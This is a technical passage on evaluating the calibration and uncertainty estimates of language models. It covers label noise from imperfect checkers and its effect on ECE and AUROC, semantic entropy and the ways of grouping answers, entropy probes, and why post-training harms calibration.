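observed = 0.95q + 0.15(1 − q) = 0.15 + 0.80q

| Honest forecast | Observed success rate | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.31 | Underconfident by 11 points |
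| 0.50 | 0.55 | Underconfident by 5 points |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | None |
| 0.90 | 0.87 | Overconfident by 3 points |

The forecaster in the table is perfectly calibrated, but with equal numbers of forecasts at each level, its measured ECE would be nearly 0.05. A proper scoring rule doesn't help, because it rewards accurate prediction of the checker's label. For the runs with a true rate of 0.20, reporting 0.20 gives an expected Brier score of 0.226, while reporting 0.31 gives a better score of 0.214. Adjusting an agent's confidence to fit these labels will therefore teach it to predict what the checker will decide rather than whether the task succeeded.

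Other checkers distort the results differently. If Datacurve's figures for SWE-bench Pro are error rates among wrong and correct patches, then when a model gives its patches a 90% chance of being correct and 90% of them are, the checker would pass 69%. At an equally accurate 20%, it would pass 22%. An evaluator could easily mistake this distortion for the overconfidence that language models often show.

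Solving the equation for q gives the correction:

q = (observed − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15 − 0.05)

The formula turns 0.31 back into 0.20 and 0.87 back into 0.90. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. METR's division by 0.68 is the special case in which reviewers reject 32% of good patches and never accept a bad one.

The correction assumes that the two error rates are the same at every confidence level, which can easily be false. When an agent is confident and wrong, the mistake may be subtle, and the checker may miss it too. Suppose the checker accepts 40% of failures among runs with an honest forecast of 0.90. The observed success rate is 0.895, the formula raises it to 0.93, and the agent looks underconfident. Measuring the error rates separately for low and high confidence fixes this, but it takes more careful marking by hand.

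The error rates must also be measured on the same kind of tasks as the results being corrected. Aggarwal and Hu's panel missed 10.7% of tasks with strict tests and wrongly flagged 4.3% of good ones. Applying the correction to the 23.4% it flagged in SWE-bench Verified gives 22.5%. But ten of the panel's twelve misses were on tasks from SWE-bench Pro, and the good tasks were clear cases that all three human annotators had approved and at least 90% of the leading agents had solved. The two judges also agreed less often on SWE-bench Verified as a whole than on the sample used to measure the error rates. The panel's error rates may therefore differ on SWE-bench Verified, which makes the 22.5% less certain.

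The correction also increases sampling error. Dividing by 0.80 makes the standard error of the success rate 1.25 times as large, and the correction becomes useless as the two error rates approach a total of 1. The 15% is itself an estimate, with a standard error of 3.6 points if it comes from 100 failures marked by hand. An error of that size would move a corrected success rate of 20% by about 4 points, but one of 90% by only half a point. An observed rate of 0.10 would give a corrected rate below zero, which shows that the sample is too small or the assumptions are wrong.

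To estimate both rates, someone has to mark a random sample of accepted runs and another of rejected runs. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests only for patches that had passed, and Aggarwal and Hu reran only patches that had failed, so neither study alone provides both rates.

### The effect on AUROC

AUROC compares a run labelled a success with a run labelled a failure. Suppose half of all runs succeed, and each label is wrong with probability p, regardless of confidence. Let A be the true AUROC. Ielanskyi and colleagues derive the measured value from the possible pairs:

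- Both labels are right, with probability (1 − p)². The run labelled a success has the higher confidence with probability A.
- One label is wrong, with probability 2p(1 − p). Both runs really had the same outcome, so the chance is 0.5.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability p². The order is reversed, and the chance is 1 − A.

Adding these up gives

measured AUROC = (1 − p)²A + p(1 − p) + p²(1 − A) = (1 − 2p)A + p

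If a fraction p of the labels are wrong, the AUROC's distance from 0.5 is multiplied by 1 − 2p. For example, if 10% of labels are wrong, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74.

Santilli and colleagues derive a more general version for unbalanced classes and unequal error rates. The factor becomes 1 − u − v, where u is the share of labelled successes that really failed and v is the share of labelled failures that really succeeded. With the checker that accepts 15% of failures and rejects 5% of successes, and a true success rate of 60%, u is 0.10 and v is 0.08, so an AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.75. On hard tasks with a true success rate of 10%, most of the labelled successes are really failures (u is 0.59), and the same AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.62. A method can therefore look nearly useless on hard tasks mainly because of the checker's errors.

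If label errors are unrelated to confidence, they shrink every method's AUROC by the same factor, so with enough data the ranking of methods stays the same.

### When the label and the confidence share a bias

Santilli and colleagues show that the ranking can change when the errors do depend on confidence. Their main example is answer length. A model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so long answers tend to get low confidence. Long answers also tend to get low ROUGE-L F1 scores and be marked wrong, as the sentence about Paris was.

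Suppose half of 100 answers are right and half are long, and length is unrelated to correctness. A method that gives all short answers one confidence score and all long answers a lower one has a true AUROC of 0.5. If the checker rejects every long answer but makes no other mistakes, it accepts 25 short answers and rejects the other 25 short ones and all 50 long ones. Counting ties as half, the measured AUROC is 50/75 + 0.5 × 25/75 = 0.83.

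Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence methods with four models and four question sets. Answer length was competitive with established methods when answers were scored by overlap or similarity measures, but it ranked last when language models judged the answers. The researchers therefore recommend language-model judges, checked against human labels for each new task. They also warn against using the same model as the judge and in the confidence method, because it may repeat its own mistakes.

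Something similar could happen with software tests. OpenAI found that models had seen some SWE-bench Verified tasks in training and could recall details that the tests require but the task description omits. A model that recognises a task may be more confident and less likely to have a correct patch rejected. If so, its confidence would seem to predict success better than it does.

Ielanskyi and colleagues show how much a researcher's choice of checker can change a method's ranking. They counted how often each method ranked among the top three, first using the average result from several judges and then using whichever checker favoured the method most. Perplexity, which is based on the average token probability, ranked in the top three in 12.5% of comparisons with the averaged judges and 44.4% with its most favourable checker. For answer length, the share rose from 31% to 56%.

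One of the several remedies they propose is to compute the AUROC separately with several judges, using different models and prompts, and report the average. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the result could reach 0.04, about as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than ten reduced it little further. Averaging makes the result more stable, but if each judge gets 10% of labels wrong at random, the average AUROC is still too close to 0.5. A majority vote of three such judges would be wrong only 2.8% of the time if their errors were independent, but judges with similar training often make the same mistakes.

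Another remedy is to use tasks that a program can check, such as code with unit tests. Ielanskyi and colleagues call the resulting labels exact. These labels are repeatable, but the audits of SWE-bench show that they can still be wrong. Generated tasks with a single known answer avoid this problem. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) built a benchmark of such tasks for long text in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*.

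Ielanskyi and colleagues also suggest tests that need no label for the answer. A good method should give higher uncertainty when a question has no answer, or when someone has shuffled the words of the passage it refers to. Finally, they combine the results into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, treating each pairing of a dataset and a model as a game between two methods. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one that the higher-rated method will do better on a given pairing. The ratings only compare methods, so even the highest-rated one may be badly calibrated.

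### When competent graders disagree

Sometimes graders disagree because one of them missed something, and a closer look resolves the disagreement. In its review of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI had five engineers judge each suspect task before reading the automated analysis, and investigated their disagreements further. Even so, the engineers judged 34.1% of the benchmark to be broken, compared with 27.4% in the automated review.

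Other disagreements remain because the task didn't define success. Wu and colleagues recommend labeling such cases "uncertain". Aggarwal and Hu do this when their judges' scores differ by at least two points on a four-point scale, which happened for 11% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

How the evaluator treats disputed cases can decide the result. Suppose an agent assigns a confidence of 0.90 to each of 100 answers. Three graders agree that 80 are right and 5 are wrong, and they split on the other 15. Counting the disputed answers as failures gives a success rate of 0.80, so the agent looks overconfident. Leaving them out gives 80/85, or 0.94, so it looks underconfident. The evaluator can conclude only that the rate is between 0.80 and 0.95, which includes 0.90 and is therefore consistent with good calibration.

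She can also score each answer by the fraction of graders who accept it. If two of the three graders accept ten of the disputed answers and one accepts the other five, the disputed answers contribute 25/3, or about 8.3, successes, and the rate is 0.88. This is the probability that a randomly chosen grader accepts a randomly chosen answer, and it is a reasonable target if any of the three might review the agent's work. If the shop's maintainer always makes the final decision, her verdict is the label, and the other graders' votes are only evidence of what she would decide.

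## Short free-text answers: grouping samples by meaning

A tester who measures confidence by agreement among samples has to compare the model's answers with one another as well as with the reference. Different wordings of the same answer complicate both comparisons. For example, a model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The model names Paris 90% of the time, but its most likely string has a probability of only 0.5.

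Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) use this example in *Semantic Uncertainty* to introduce semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. The ordinary entropy of the three strings is 0.94 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). It would be the same if the strings were "Paris", "Rome" and "London". Adding the probabilities of the two Paris strings leaves 0.9 and 0.1, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.33 nats.

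Averaging the uncertainty over the tokens of an answer doesn't solve the problem, because the average treats uncertainty about wording the same as uncertainty about the city. A model can spread its probability over several ways to begin the sentence while putting nearly all of it on one city.

### From ten samples to one number

The calculation has four steps.

1. Sample the model several times, usually ten, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary.
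2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Find each group's probability. If the token probabilities are available, add up the probabilities of the different strings in the group and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. Otherwise, use the group's share of the samples.
4. Take the entropy of the groups: SE = −Σ p(C) ln p(C), where p(C) is the probability of group C.

Kuhn and colleagues group answers by entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. "It launched on 1 October 1998" entails "It launched in 1998", but the reverse is not true, so they go into different groups. A small language model trained to recognise entailment makes each judgement. Its input includes the question as well as the answers, because an answer like "Paris" is not a statement by itself.

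Ten answers make 45 pairs, and each pair needs a check in both directions. To save time, the algorithm compares a new answer with only one member of each existing group.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, naming Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90. The table also shows what happens if the comparison rule makes a mistake.

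| Grouping | Group sizes | Semantic entropy | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 | 0.6 |
| Four of the Canberra answers separated from the other two | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 | 0.4 |
| Canberra and Sydney merged | 9, 1 | 0.33 | 0.9 |
| Every answer in its own group | ten groups of 1 | 2.30 | 0.1 |

The model's answers are the same in every row. Wrongly splitting a group makes the model look less certain than it is, and wrongly merging two groups makes it look more certain. Semantic confidence, shown in the last column, changes just as much.

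Ten samples can also miss some meanings. An answer that the model gives 5% of the time will be absent from ten samples 60% of the time, so the count-based entropy tends to be too low. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) corrects for this by estimating how many meanings the model could produce, including those the sample missed. This estimate was by itself a good signal of wrong answers.

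### Early results and a faulty formula

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT language models with up to 30 billion parameters. It was better than ordinary entropy, similarity of wording or P(True) at predicting which answers were correct, and its lead grew with model size. To check the grouping, they labelled 300 generated answers by hand. The entailment rule was right for 92.7% of them on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, where the model is given a passage containing the answer.

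The method became widely known through a 2024 *Nature* paper by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They tested six models on five sets of questions, with answers about a sentence long. Over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790 for telling wrong answers from right ones, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal states. The count-based version, which needs no token probabilities, did about as well as the full one. The models tested, such as Llama 2 and Falcon, are now far behind the best.

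The original formula for the last step was flawed because it gave rare meanings as much weight as common ones. Kuhn and colleagues averaged −ln p(C) over the groups they had found, counting each group once regardless of how many sampled strings it contained. The average would be a valid estimate if it had one term per sampled string, because likely groups would then appear more often.

The equal-weight formula can rank a model whose answers split evenly as more certain than one whose answers mostly agree. If nine of ten answers agree, it gives (0.11 + 2.30)/2 = 1.20, but if the answers split five to five, it gives only 0.69. The entropy formula in step 4 gives 0.33 and 0.69, which is the right order.

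Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues pointed out the error in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* (2024) and measured its effect with four OPT models. Weighting each group by its probability raised the AUROC by 0.014 to 0.027 on TriviaQA and CoQA. On TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common misconceptions, the AUROC rose from 0.41–0.51 to 0.78–0.90. The exact size of that increase is doubtful because the labels came from word overlap, which is a flawed measure. Anyone comparing older results should still check which formula each one used.

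Aichberger and colleagues also changed how the alternatives are sampled. Their method finds the words that matter most to the meaning of a first answer, replaces one with a likely alternative, and has the model finish the sentence. It then reweights the results, because the replacements make some answers more common than they would be in ordinary sampling. On CoQA, ten answers produced this way contained 74% more distinct meanings than ten ordinary samples. But with the corrected formula, this sampling method improved the AUROC by less than 0.01 on CoQA and TriviaQA, and in one case made it slightly worse.

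### Same meaning or same answer

Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which the grouping failed. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model replied "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The entailment rule put these in different groups, and the resulting high entropy wrongly marked the answer as unreliable. The rule was logically correct because the two answers differ in meaning, but they agree on the year, which was probably all the questioner wanted. Separating them would have been right if the question had been about the exact day.

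Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that this is the main weakness of the approach. They divide each method into a comparison rule, which scores how similar two answers are, and a formula that turns the scores into one number. Researchers had focused mostly on the formula and borrowed the rule from models built for other purposes.

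Three kinds of borrowed rule are common. The first uses entailment models. The second uses sentence encoders, which turn a text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The third compares hidden states, the internal values that the answering model computes as it writes. Hoche and colleagues built pairs of answers to expose the weak points of each kind, and scored the same pairs with an encoder they had trained to compare answers by meaning.

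| Borrowed rule | Pair of answers | Score should be | Borrowed rule's score | Trained encoder's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | The shortest and longest correct answers to a question | High | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Entailment model | A correct sentence and the bare reference, such as "Paris" | High | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Sentence encoder | A correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | Low | 0.91 | 0.45 |
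| Hidden states | A right and a wrong answer with the same last four words | Low | 0.87 | 0.35 |

The entailment model fails when the longer answer adds a detail that the shorter one doesn't imply, such as the year a book came out. The sentence encoder responds to the shared topic and wording. The hidden states at the last token mostly reflect how the sentence ends.

Hoche and colleagues chose difficult pairs on purpose, and the shortest and longest of 20 answers will differ more than most pairs do. Their scores therefore show where the rules fail, but give little evidence of how often that happens in ordinary use. They don't necessarily contradict the accuracy of more than 92% that Kuhn and colleagues found by hand.

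To train their encoder, Hoche and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer 3,160 questions ten times each, and a second model marked the answers against the references. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one. From each, the training takes two right answers, a and b, and a wrong answer w. The encoder reads each answer together with the question and produces a vector, and the similarity s of two answers is the product of their vectors. The training minimises

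max(0, s(a, w) − s(a, b) + 0.2)

This penalty disappears once the similarity between the two right answers exceeds the similarity between a and the wrong one by at least 0.2. All three answers concern the same question, so the encoder can't separate them by topic and has to rely on the fact that differs. The resulting uncertainty score had a mean AUROC of 0.759. This fell to 0.705 when the wrong answers came from other questions, and to 0.742 when the encoder didn't see the question.

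Hoche and colleagues then put the encoder into seven existing methods and tested them on 18 combinations of models and question sets, half of them with questions about images. The encoder improved the AUROC in 120 of the 126 comparisons. The best mean AUROC rose from 0.68 with a borrowed rule to 0.76 with the trained encoder, and the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.61 to 0.73. The encoder is also faster, because it processes each answer once instead of processing every pair. It compared 20 answers in 0.03 seconds, while the entailment model took more than a second.

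In one check, Hoche and colleagues found that the encoder scored two ways of saying that the capital of France is Madrid at 0.98, about the same as two ways of saying Paris. This suggests that it learned to recognise matching answers rather than right ones, so it can still compare two wrong answers. A more serious limitation is that training assumes all right answers to a question are equivalent. For "Name a river in France", this would teach the encoder to treat the Seine and the Loire as the same answer.

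Grouping answers by the encoder's similarity scores still requires a cut-off. Hoche and colleagues set it at 0.5, which is close to the average scores of 0.45 and 0.57 in the table, so many pairs must fall on the wrong side. Raising the cut-off to 0.7 improved the AUROC of the count-based entropy from 0.724 to 0.751, but they kept 0.5 in their main results to avoid tuning on the test data.

### Other ways to group the answers

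A rule that judges pairs separately can also give inconsistent matches. Suppose it matches answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If A comes first, B joins its group and C starts a new one, so the entropy is 0.64. If B comes first, A and C both join its group and the entropy is 0.

*A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models* (Liu, 2025) removes this dependence on order by treating each judgement as a noisy measurement. The method compares every pair of answers, links the two if the judge marks them as matching, and looks for densely linked clusters. As the number of answers grows, the estimated entropy approaches the true entropy. The proof assumes that the judge's errors are random, with one error rate for matching pairs and another for the rest. If the judge consistently separates long answers from short ones that mean the same thing, more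 comparisons won't correct this error.

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) drops the entailment model and groups answers directly by their sentence-encoder vectors. The algorithm tries different numbers of groups and selects for groups that are compact and far apart. Each group is represented by one of its actual answers, so a tester can read these to see which meanings the model's answers were split between. The method had the best or tied-best AUROC in 15 of 20 combinations of models and question sets.

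Most of the gains over ordinary semantic entropy were small. With Falcon on TriviaQA, for example, the new method's AUROC was 0.796, compared with 0.791 for semantic entropy, with an uncertainty of about 0.02 on each. Raveendran and colleagues also used labelled answers to tune two settings for each model and question set, while semantic entropy needs no labels. On arithmetic word problems, the new method did worse than one of the older ones with three of the four models, perhaps because a sentence encoder places "17 apples" very close to "18 apples". The algorithm they describe also puts all the answers in one group only if their vectors are practically identical, so ten different ways of saying Paris would fall into at least two groups.

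Answer length helps to explain the large improvement that Hoche and colleagues found. Raveendran and colleagues asked for answers "as briefly as possible", and the standard entailment-based method scored between 0.78 and 0.79 on TriviaQA with Llama-2-7B and Falcon. Hoche and colleagues set no limit on length, and the same method averaged 0.58 over three other models. Their encoder raised that average to 0.84. The models differ, so this is a rough comparison, but a tester who can ask for short answers probably has much less to gain from a better rule for comparing answers.

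Soft methods measure how similar two answers are instead of deciding whether they match. Kernel language entropy treats the answers as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar answers. A formula for how heat spreads through the network gives a matrix K of how closely the answers are connected. The method scales K so that its diagonal sums to 1, then computes −Tr(K ln K), the entropy of K's eigenvalues. If the answers form completely separate groups, this can reproduce ordinary semantic entropy.

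A simpler related method computes entropy directly from the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarity scores. For two answers with similarity s, the scaled eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. A similarity of 0.5 gives eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, and an entropy of 0.56. Hard grouping would give either 0, if the answers were grouped together, or 0.69, if they were kept apart. But a soft formula still gives misleading results if the comparison rule is bad. If a sentence encoder gives a "Paris" sentence and a "Madrid" sentence a similarity of 0.91, the entropy is only 0.18, and the model looks nearly certain.

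In tests by Hoche and colleagues, changing the comparison rule raised the mean AUROC more than changing the formula did. Replacing the entailment model with the trained encoder raised it by 0.12 for semantic entropy and 0.08 for kernel entropy. Replacing semantic entropy with kernel entropy raised it by 0.07 with the entailment model and 0.03 with the trained encoder.

### Predicting the entropy without sampling

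Sampling ten extra answers to every question takes a lot of compute. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's hidden state whether its semantic entropy would be high or low. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer per question. To make the training data, they sample ten answers to each question, compute the semantic entropy, and split the questions into high and low groups at the value that makes the scores within each group most alike. This requires no labels for right and wrong answers.

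The probes distinguished high entropy from low with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. They worked slightly less well on the hidden state just before the model began to answer. The highest scores came from a set of biomedical questions, many of them yes-or-no questions whose answers have few possible meanings, so a probe could do well there just by recognising the type of question.

In a more convincing test, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B passages that contained the answers to TriviaQA questions. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its mean entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had not been trained on questions with passages.

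On the kinds of questions they were trained on, the entropy probes found wrong answers about as well as probes trained directly on whether answers were right. On new question sets, the entropy probes' AUROC was 2 to 11 points higher, depending on the model and the length of the answers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to read from a model's hidden states than correctness because uncertainty is a property of the model itself, while correctness depends on the outside world. The entropy probes still did worse than sampling ten answers, so they make most sense where sampling would take too much compute.

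### One false answer, repeated

If a model answers "Sydney" all ten times, the answers form one group with a probability of 1, so the semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if all ten answers were "Canberra". A better rule for comparing answers wouldn't change this, because ten identical answers belong in one group. A probe trained to predict the entropy will learn to predict a low value for such a question, even if the answer is wrong.

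Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so they change with the random seed. They exclude errors that a model repeats because it learned a common misconception. Farquhar said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) argues that semantic entropy and most of its rivals measure only whether a model is consistent with itself, and so give a false sense of safety. The paper also reports that the methods rate different questions as most uncertain. When a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model answered a set of science questions, the 10% rated most uncertain by semantic entropy and the 10% rated most uncertain by P(True) had about 15%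 of their questions in common. Two random selections of that size would share 10%.

That is a strong reason not to treat any one of these scores as the model's true uncertainty. Consistency is still useful, though. An AUROC of 0.79 means that many of the errors in those tests were arbitrary enough to make the samples disagree. How many errors are arbitrary varies with the model and the questions, and you need labelled answers to find out.

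Some methods try to catch a false consensus by looking at the shape of the groups. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi, 2026) gives an invented example with nine answers of Sydney and one of Canberra. The entropy of these answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is 0.55, just under a cut-off of 0.58, so the system would answer "Sydney". The paper's method increases the score when the largest group is small, loose or poorly represented by its central answer. In this example, the score rises to 0.62 and the system declines to answer.

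The adjustment multiplies the odds u/(1 − u), where u is the rescaled entropy. When u is 0, the odds are 0 and no multiplier can change them. The method can therefore help when a few samples differ from the rest, but it can't detect the error when all ten samples give the same wrong answer.

Catching errors that a model repeats across its samples requires evidence from outside those samples. *Uncovering Confident Failures* adds the disagreement between several language models of similar size, which can expose an error that only one of them makes. It does not expose a misconception that all of them learned, because they will agree on it.

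### Why the entropy is not a probability

Entropy ranges from 0 to the natural logarithm of the number of samples, so the maximum is 2.30 for ten samples and 3.00 for twenty. An entropy of 0.90 therefore does not mean a 90% chance. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so a method can have a high AUROC without producing probabilities.

Even ranking by entropy can mislead about a particular answer. If one model's ten samples split 7, 1, 1, 1, the entropy is 0.94, and if another's split 5, 5, it is 0.69. The second model looks more certain, although its leading answer has only half of the samples and the first model's has 70%. A user who receives one answer wants to know whether that answer is right, but entropy describes the spread of all the answers, so it is the same for a common answer as for a rare one. The share of samples that agree with the answer is at least on the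 same scale as a probability, though it too can be far from the actual success rate.

A tester can turn entropies into probabilities by collecting labelled answers and finding the success rate at each level of entropy. At zero entropy, that rate will be below 100% if the model consistently gives the same wrong answer to any of the questions. Some zero-entropy results also occur by chance, since a model that gives its most common answer 90% of the time will give it in all ten samples 35% of the time. The rates hold only for similar questions and the same model, temperature, number of samples and comparison rule.

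Karimi and colleagues instead use labelled questions to choose a cut-off for the uncertainty score. The model answers only when the score is below the cut-off. The method is designed to keep the error rate among answered questions under a chosen limit, provided that new questions come from the same source as the labelled ones. This is enough to decide when to answer, but it doesn't give the probability that an individual answer is correct.

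Better ranking doesn't guarantee better probabilities either. Hoche and colleagues used held-out data to convert every method's scores into confidences, then measured the ECE. For kernel entropy, the trained encoder improved the AUROC on all six question sets but made the ECE worse on four. On TriviaQA, the AUROC rose from 0.747 to 0.855 and the ECE from 0.127 to 0.140.

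## Whether the share of sampled answers is an honest probability

If six of ten samples name Canberra, the semantic confidence is 0.6. If majorities of that size are right about 60% of the time, a tester can use the share directly as a probability, without needing labelled answers to convert it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that when base models give short answers, the share is close to how often the answers are right, although nobody trained the models for this. The match is often not close for post-trained models and models that reason before answering.

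### Calibration with respect to a grouping

The definition starts with a function B, which takes a question and a text and returns one of a finite number of answer classes. For the capital of France, B sends "Paris" and "It's Paris" to one class and "London" to another. The model's probability for a class k is the total probability of the texts in it:

π(k) = the sum of p(z | question) over all texts z with B(z) = k

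Semantic confidence is the largest of these probabilities, which the tester estimates from the samples. A model is calibrated with respect to B if

Pr(top class is right | π(top class) = c) = c, for every c that occurs

This concerns only the top class. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect models to get the probabilities of all the classes right, which is a stronger property.

The same model can be calibrated for one choice of B and not for another. If B returns the letter of a multiple-choice option, the definition reduces to ordinary multiple-choice calibration. If B puts every text in a single class, any model is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence and accuracy are both 1. A calibration result is therefore only as informative as the grouping. Calibration also guarantees little about any single question. A model can put 98% of its probability on Sydney and still be calibrated if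 it is right on 98% of the questions where it is that confident.

### Why pretraining might produce it

Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose that on questions where a model's semantic confidence is 0.70, its top answer is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every text that expresses the top answer by 0.64 on these questions, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1, would reduce the confidence to 0.60 and lower the average loss. The loss would rise by ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.154 nats on the 60% of questions where the top answer is right and fall by ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.288 nats on the rest, for an average fall of 0.023 nats per question.

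Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated with respect to B if and only if no reweighting of this kind can lower its loss. They also prove that a model is close to calibrated if and only if such reweighting can lower its loss only slightly. But correcting a small error lowers the loss very little. If the top answer were right 68% of the time instead of 60%, the correction would save only 0.001 nats, so the argument gives more reason to expect large gaps to disappear than small ones.

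A language model writes one token at a time, so it must apply the correction from the first token. Suppose it begins half its answers with "It's" and half with "The", and reaches the top answer 90% of the time after "It's" and 50% of the time after "The". The correction lowers the probability of "It's" from 0.50 to 0.45. To compute that, the model needs both percentages before it names a city. A second theorem shows that, given these intermediate probabilities, a small circuit can convert the original next-token probabilities into the corrected ones.

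The rest of the argument is conjecture. The circuit theorem shows that the correction is easy to represent, but this doesn't guarantee that training will find it. The argument also assumes that pretraining leaves no easy improvement unused. Earlier work proved a related result for neural networks in general, but nobody has proved it for language models. The theory also requires the test questions to resemble the pretraining data. Nakkiran and colleagues say that TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, fails this condition, so miscalibration there would not count against the theory.

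These steps lead to the prediction that a base model will be calibrated if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will divide among the classes. The model doesn't need to be able to identify the right answer, so a tester can check this condition without outcome labels.

### What the experiments found

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on base and post-trained models, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition problems), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. Five solved examples in the prompt showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after writing out its reasoning (a chain of thought). They tested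 chains of thought only on the mathematics problems.

They drew 50 samples for each question at a temperature of 1. A tester who draws only ten samples should expect some extra overconfidence, because the top share is the largest of several noisy estimates. If two answers each have a probability of 0.5, the larger share averages 0.62 with ten samples and 0.56 with 50.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered briefly or in a sentence, including those with under a billion parameters. Larger or more accurate models were no better calibrated. Other combinations of model type and answer style were often poorly calibrated, as these errors for three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2 show, measured with a smoothed version of ECE.

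| Version and answer style | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, brief | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, chain of thought | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Post-trained, brief | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Post-trained, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Post-trained, chain of thought | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

An error of 0.94 means that the model gave almost the same answer every time and was almost always wrong. The format may partly explain this error. Qwen models sometimes reasoned even when the prompt asked for only the answer, and Nakkiran and colleagues discarded the long replies, so the short answers that remained may not be typical.

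Chains of thought made the base models underconfident. Suppose each chain reaches the right answer 60% of the time and the wrong answers are scattered. The most common of 50 answers will almost always be right, but its share will be only about 0.6. That share is far too low as the probability that the most common answer is right, though it is correct as the probability that one new chain will be right. Post-trained models with chains of thought were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2, so a tester can't assume the direction of the error.

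To find out which part of post-training harms calibration, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, were better calibrated. The third version, which had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model towards the answers people prefer, was significantly miscalibrated. In the conference version of the paper, Nakkiran and colleagues broaden their explanation from reinforcement learning to instruction tuning in general, but this comparison better supports the narrower claim about reinforcement learning.

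They also tested the predicted condition directly. For five Qwen2.5 base models and all three answer styles, they trained a small add-on to give the model's final answers to GSM8K questions without reasoning first. Calibration was good where the add-on could closely match the distribution of the model's answers, and poor where it couldn't. This fits the theory, but the test covered only 15 combinations, and most of the badly calibrated ones used chains of thought, so some other effect of reasoning could explain the pattern.

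### Why rewards push the share up

The loss argument fails for a model trained on rewards. Suppose one answer has a 0.7 chance of being right and another has a 0.3 chance. The logarithmic loss used in pretraining is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the model is instead rewarded with 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one, sampling with those probabilities gives an average reward of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while always choosing the first answer gives 0.70. Training therefore pushes the first answer's share of the samples towards 1, although that answer is still right only 70% of the time. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives the same explanation for the poor calibration of models trained with reinforcement learning.

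Evidence from token probabilities on fixed answers supports the same conclusion. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that ECE rose by an average of 13 points after post-training, and that putting the question in the chat format added almost 3 more. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), supervised fine-tuning reduced ECE to about 7% on common-sense questions and 4% on content moderation. Models trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, stayed extremely overconfident. But the GRPO models reasoned before they answered and the others didn't, so the comparison can't separate the effects of rewards from those of reasoning.

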